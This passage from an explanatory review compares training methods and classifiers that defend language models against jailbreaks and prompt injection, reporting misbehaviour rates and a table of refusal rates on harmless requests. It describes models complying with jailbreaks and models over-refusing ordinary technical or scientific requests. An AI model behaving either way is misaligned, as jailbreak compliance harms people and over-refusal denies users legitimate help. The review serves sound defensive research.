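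The experiments don't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the best responses were also more careful and closer to Anthropic's constitution in other ways. When the researchers skipped the final rewriting of the advice, misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as before training. The quality of the advice clearly mattered, but the rewriting could have improved the recommendations as well as the reasoning. A cleaner test would keep the recommendations identical and remove only the explanations.

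Anthropic has proposed a related method, model spec midtraining, which trains a model on documents about its rules and their purpose before training it on examples of good behaviour. The rationale is that examples alone fit more than one rule, as when a network sorted pictures of stars and moons by position rather than by shape.

Kutasov and colleagues reported in May that Anthropic was using their methods in every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training still "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The methods can therefore be an improvement without having solved the general problem.

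There is also some evidence that targeted training can work more broadly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten known failures, including compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers could already measure these failures, and developers can't train against a weakness in the same way before someone has found it.

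Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train a model directly against a specific jailbreak. That seems right if the developer treats the training as a repair to one weakness and then tests variations, since models that resist one disguise have often failed to resist the next.

### The cost in refused requests

The defences differ greatly in how often they refuse requests, although the available figures cover very different kinds of request.

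| Defence | What researchers measured | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ on Llama 3 | Harmless technical texts with security terms | 70.5%, up from 0% |
| SecAlign on Llama 3 | Harmless technical texts with security terms | 24.6%, up from 0% |
| Past-tense training on GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmless borderline requests | 22%, up from 3% |
| Constitutional Classifiers, prototype | Claude.ai traffic | About 44% |
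| Constitutional Classifiers, improved | Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 points more than without them |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.05% |

Of these defenses, the final classifier system probably disrupts ordinary users least. It would have blocked 0.05% of real traffic over a month, including any requests it was right to block, so its rate of false refusals must be lower still. The rates for StruQ, SecAlign and past-tense training come from requests chosen to be difficult, and would be much lower on everyday requests.

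The prompt-based defences and *Teaching Claude Why* don't have comparable figures. Training on better reasons might reduce harmful behaviour without making a model more cautious, but the main tests in that study measured misbehaviour, so they don't show whether the model became more cautious.

A fair comparison would set each defence to refuse the same share of harmless requests and then measure how many attacks get through. Otherwise, a classifier can look more secure just because it has a stricter threshold. Cunningham and colleagues controlled for this when they compared classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks. They set each threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

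Even when the overall refusal rate is low, some users may be refused often. Suppose 1% of conversations concern biology or chemistry and all the refusals fall among them. A system that refuses 0.05% of all conversations would then refuse 5% of those. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers they compared it with, so researchers and students may well receive many of the refusals.
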